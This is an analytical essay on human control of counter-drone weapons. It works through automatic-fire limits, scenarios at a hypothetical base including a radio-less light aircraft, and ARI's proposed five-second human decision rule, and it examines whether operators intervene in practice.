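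The commander should keep automatic mode separate from the Army's air-raid warnings, which are white, yellow or red depending on how likely an attack is. Army rules let subordinate commanders raise a warning for their own area but not lower it. This makes sense for sending people to shelter, but if a red warning also switched the gun to automatic mode, a subordinate could authorise automatic fire just by raising the warning as a precaution.

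A base in the United States would need a stricter plan. The FAA would have to approve the closed airspace, and US law does not settle whether a jammer may act against each drone without a person's decision. In its handbook, the task force also expects machines to have less latitude at home than in combat, as Inside Unmanned Systems reports. But the April agreement on the border laser is a domestic precedent for setting conditions beforehand. It allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which reduces the need for emergency airspace closures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026).

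### Three events

On a quiet afternoon, a stray hobby quadcopter approaches from the west at 15 metres per second. Automatic mode is off. In the outer zone, the system tracks the drone while the operator asks the police to look for its pilot. When the drone enters the inner zone, the jammer starts by itself, and the drone lands, flies back to its starting point or crashes in a field. If the drone keeps coming, it takes 67 seconds to reach the fence, so the operator has time to look at it through the camera and decide whether to use the gun.

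The airport stays open because the drone is on the other side of the base. This matters because, according to the handbook, a drone meant to cause disruption can succeed just by forcing an airspace closure.

Twenty attack drones approach together from the west at 50 metres per second during an alert, with automatic mode on. If the radar detects them at 10 km, the operator has 170 seconds for decisions. Judging all twenty at 6 seconds each takes 120 seconds, so a person can approve every interceptor. If a fifth of the interceptors miss, four drones reach the inner zone, which they take 20 seconds to cross. Jamming takes up the first 3 seconds, leaving 17 for the gun. If the gun needs 4 seconds for each drone and never misses, it stops all four with one second to spare.

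The plan does worse if a hill hides the drones until they are 3 km away. The operator then has 30 seconds and could judge only five drones individually, but can approve the whole group in 15 seconds after checking that nothing friendly is among them. The interceptors strike 15 seconds before the drones reach the fence. The gun must hold fire until then to avoid hitting the interceptors, so it has time to stop only three of the four remaining drones. The fourth gets through, and the base depends on its shelters. A second gun would help more than removing the operator, who has already made the only decision this raid requires.

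A light aircraft is flying towards the airport from the west at about 50 metres per second, the same speed as the attack drones. Its electrical system has failed, so the private pilot has no working radio or transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. In the outer zone, no weapon may attack the aircraft without approval. The operator has almost three minutes to call the control tower and use the camera, which should show an aeroplane about 11 metres across.

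The danger is greater if the pilot is losing height and glides into the inner zone during an alert. The aircraft is then low, fast enough and heading for the base, and jamming will not turn it away. Only the size check stops the gun from firing. In fog the camera may not detect anything, and the gun then holds fire. This protects the pilot, but the gun also won't fire by itself at real attackers. The officer on watch can still approve each shot, but has far less time to do so.

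The automatic shut-off on the border laser might not protect this pilot. In the March tests, signals from commercial aircraft triggered it, and the pilot's aircraft sends none. Colonel Scott McLellan of the task force told DefenseScoop that the laser also did not fire in tests with "unknown aircraft", but he did not explain how it recognised them. The base would need to test such a device with an aircraft whose transponder is off before relying on it.

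### The five-second proposal

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any "autonomous lethal engagement". Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay. The proposal does not list those systems, but the exclusion seems meant for weapons like the gun at the hypothetical base. A similar exemption already frees such guns from the Pentagon's senior review.

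The exclusion is necessary because some drones leave no time for a decision, but it means the rule would do little where operators are most overloaded. Without the exclusion, an operator who gave each of the twenty drones a five-second window in turn would need 100 seconds. That is possible if the radar detects the drones at 10 km, but at 3 km there is time for only six windows. If all twenty windows opened at once, the operator would have a quarter of a second per drone, and the system would comply with the rule even if nobody had assessed any of the targets. A better rule would guarantee five seconds of one person's attention for each target, or for each group that the person approves together.

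The proposal also leaves some doubt about what happens after the five seconds. ARI says the rule would make human approval the norm and autonomous fire an exception that someone has to justify. But a weapon that waited five seconds and then fired unless someone stopped it would also provide a window. Congress would have to specify that the weapon may not fire if no one responds.

ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people understand a situation. It states that people need about 3 seconds for even minimal awareness and that more time helps until about 7 seconds. One source is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), a laboratory study of automated driving. In a later paper, Lu, Happee and de Winter put the time that visually distracted drivers need at about 7 seconds. Times vary widely between people and situations. EE World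 reports that drivers in another experiment took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from the automation when nothing was urgent.

An operator has to work out from a symbol on a screen who is flying an aircraft and why, whereas a driver looks at a real road and mostly needs to know where the other cars are. Five seconds is therefore probably too short for a doubtful track, and ARI calls the figure a lower bound. ARI also argues in its paper that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second rule. Its example is the Tornado shooting, which it says took less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide.

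The rule would achieve more in attacks on people. Waiting five seconds barely lengthens an attack drone's half-hour mission, so speed is rarely a good reason for an exception. More importantly, a person can use the five seconds only if they can see the target and communicate with the weapon. A drone that hunts for people after losing its radio link, as Russia's V2U may do, could not comply. Its users would have to program it to break off the attack when the link failed, or obtain a waiver and tell Congress. The need for a working link would be a real restriction, and the length of the delay would matter little.

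Five seconds is not enough to judge whether a person is a fighter, a civilian or someone trying to surrender. A five-second minimum would also permit the 20-second reviews that an Israeli officer described in Gaza. For attacks on people, Congress could set a much longer minimum or, better, specify the evidence a person must examine before approving the attack. ARI accepts that time alone does not ensure good judgment. It also wants suppliers to document, before they win a contract, what data they trained a system on, how it fails and where it should not be used. A commander could use this document to set limits, such as forbidding automatic fire in fog if the maker had tested the camera only in clear weather.

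### When the plan is wrong

The main objection to deciding in advance is that plans fail in situations planners did not foresee. A person on the spot may notice that something is odd, while a machine keeps applying the rule. ARI describes how the Maven targeting software, trained on images from the Middle East, was of little use for monitoring refugees when Russia invaded Ukraine, until developers added images of Ukraine to its training data. An engineer looking for bugs beforehand would not have found the problem, because the software was working as designed but in a place it was not designed for.

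Enemies will also look for gaps in these limits. Someone who learned the rules at the invented base could fly drones just below 30 metres per second, send six cheap decoys to use up the gun's target limit, or approach over the airport, where the gun may not fire at all. ARI warns that enemies can manipulate any system in this way if they can predict its behaviour. Keeping the numbers secret and changing them often would help, but enemies would still know where the airport is.

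Supporters of the middle position can reply that narrow limits and a safe default reduce the harm from a bad plan even if nobody foresaw what went wrong. This is convincing where the limits don't depend on the software that may be failing. A program may classify a helicopter as a drone with high confidence, in which case a rule to stop when confidence is low gives no protection. But a clock still turns the gun off after 30 minutes, a counter stops it after six targets, and a steel block on the mounting prevents it from pointing at the airport. The worst mistake may still kill people, but the commander can describe beforehand how far the harm could spread.

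Holding fire may be the more dangerous choice for people on the base, so the plan also needs shelters, a second weapon and someone ready to approve shots by hand. Holding fire by default works best against an isolated surprise, such as the light aircraft, and worst against an enemy who deliberately causes surprises. For example, if jamming the link to the stop control made the gun hold fire, an attacker would start by jamming it. The base could run that link through a buried cable, but it can't remove every such trade-off.

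How much commanders should delegate depends on how badly the plan could fail, as well as how often. An automatic gun confined to a kilometre of closed airspace can fail seriously, but its confinement limits the damage. Similar limits are much harder to write for software that chooses targets across a whole region.

### Whether operators intervene

The plan also assumes that the officer on watch will press the stop control when something goes wrong, but ARI argues that supervision of automatic weapons "collapses under realistic operational conditions". Its evidence is mainly the Patriot shootings and general research on automation bias, which show that supervision can fail, but not how often. Soldiers using Maven in exercises did switch off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall, though they had more time than a gun crew would.

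Published tests of counter-drone weapons have mostly measured the equipment. The trials of the border laser tested whether the system would stop its operator, but did not test whether a person would intervene to stop the system. The unexpected shut-off briefly puzzled the testers but did no harm on a range. During an attack, a crew that did not understand a shut-off might waste time or try to override it. An October 2025 exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida showed that jammers could have limited range and that drones were hard to catch with nets and hard to hit with rifles at night. The handbook's lessons from the exercise do not cover how often crews corrected a machine.

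Task Force 401 has adopted common standards for testing counter-drone equipment because results were scattered across the armed forces and varied in quality, according to C-UAS Hub. Common standards would make it easier to compare crews as well as weapons, if testers recorded what the crews did. The standards matter more now that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told officials, in an autumn memorandum, to reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions, Newsroom America reports. Data from an empty desert range may show that a gun hits drones, but not that its crew can recognize a light aircraft near an airport.

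Training is also uneven. The US Army's *Maneuver Short Range Air Defense in Brigade Combat Team Operations* describes a brigade exercise in which commanders issued about two dozen shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles to soldiers who were not part of the air-defence plan. It was unclear whether these soldiers had qualified on the weapon, and the paper adds that units have struggled to keep up their skills. Soldiers who have not been shown a zone's boundaries may fire on the friendly helicopters it was meant to protect.

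The Pentagon has begun to address this through training and drills. JKO (2025), a newsletter of the military's online training service, announced three counter-drone courses that the organisers plan to update regularly. The December 2025 guidance also directs base commanders to run rigorous drills, according to Unmanned Airspace. Neither announcement gives results, and completing a course does not show that someone will stop a gun in time.

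A base could time how long its crew takes to stop the gun by flying a friendly drone through the inner zone during a drill, with the gun in automatic mode but unloaded. If the gun needs 4 seconds for each target and the crew takes 8 seconds to react, the gun will have attacked two friendly drones before it stops. The commander could then train the crew to react faster, make the gun wait longer before firing, or lower the limit from six targets to two.
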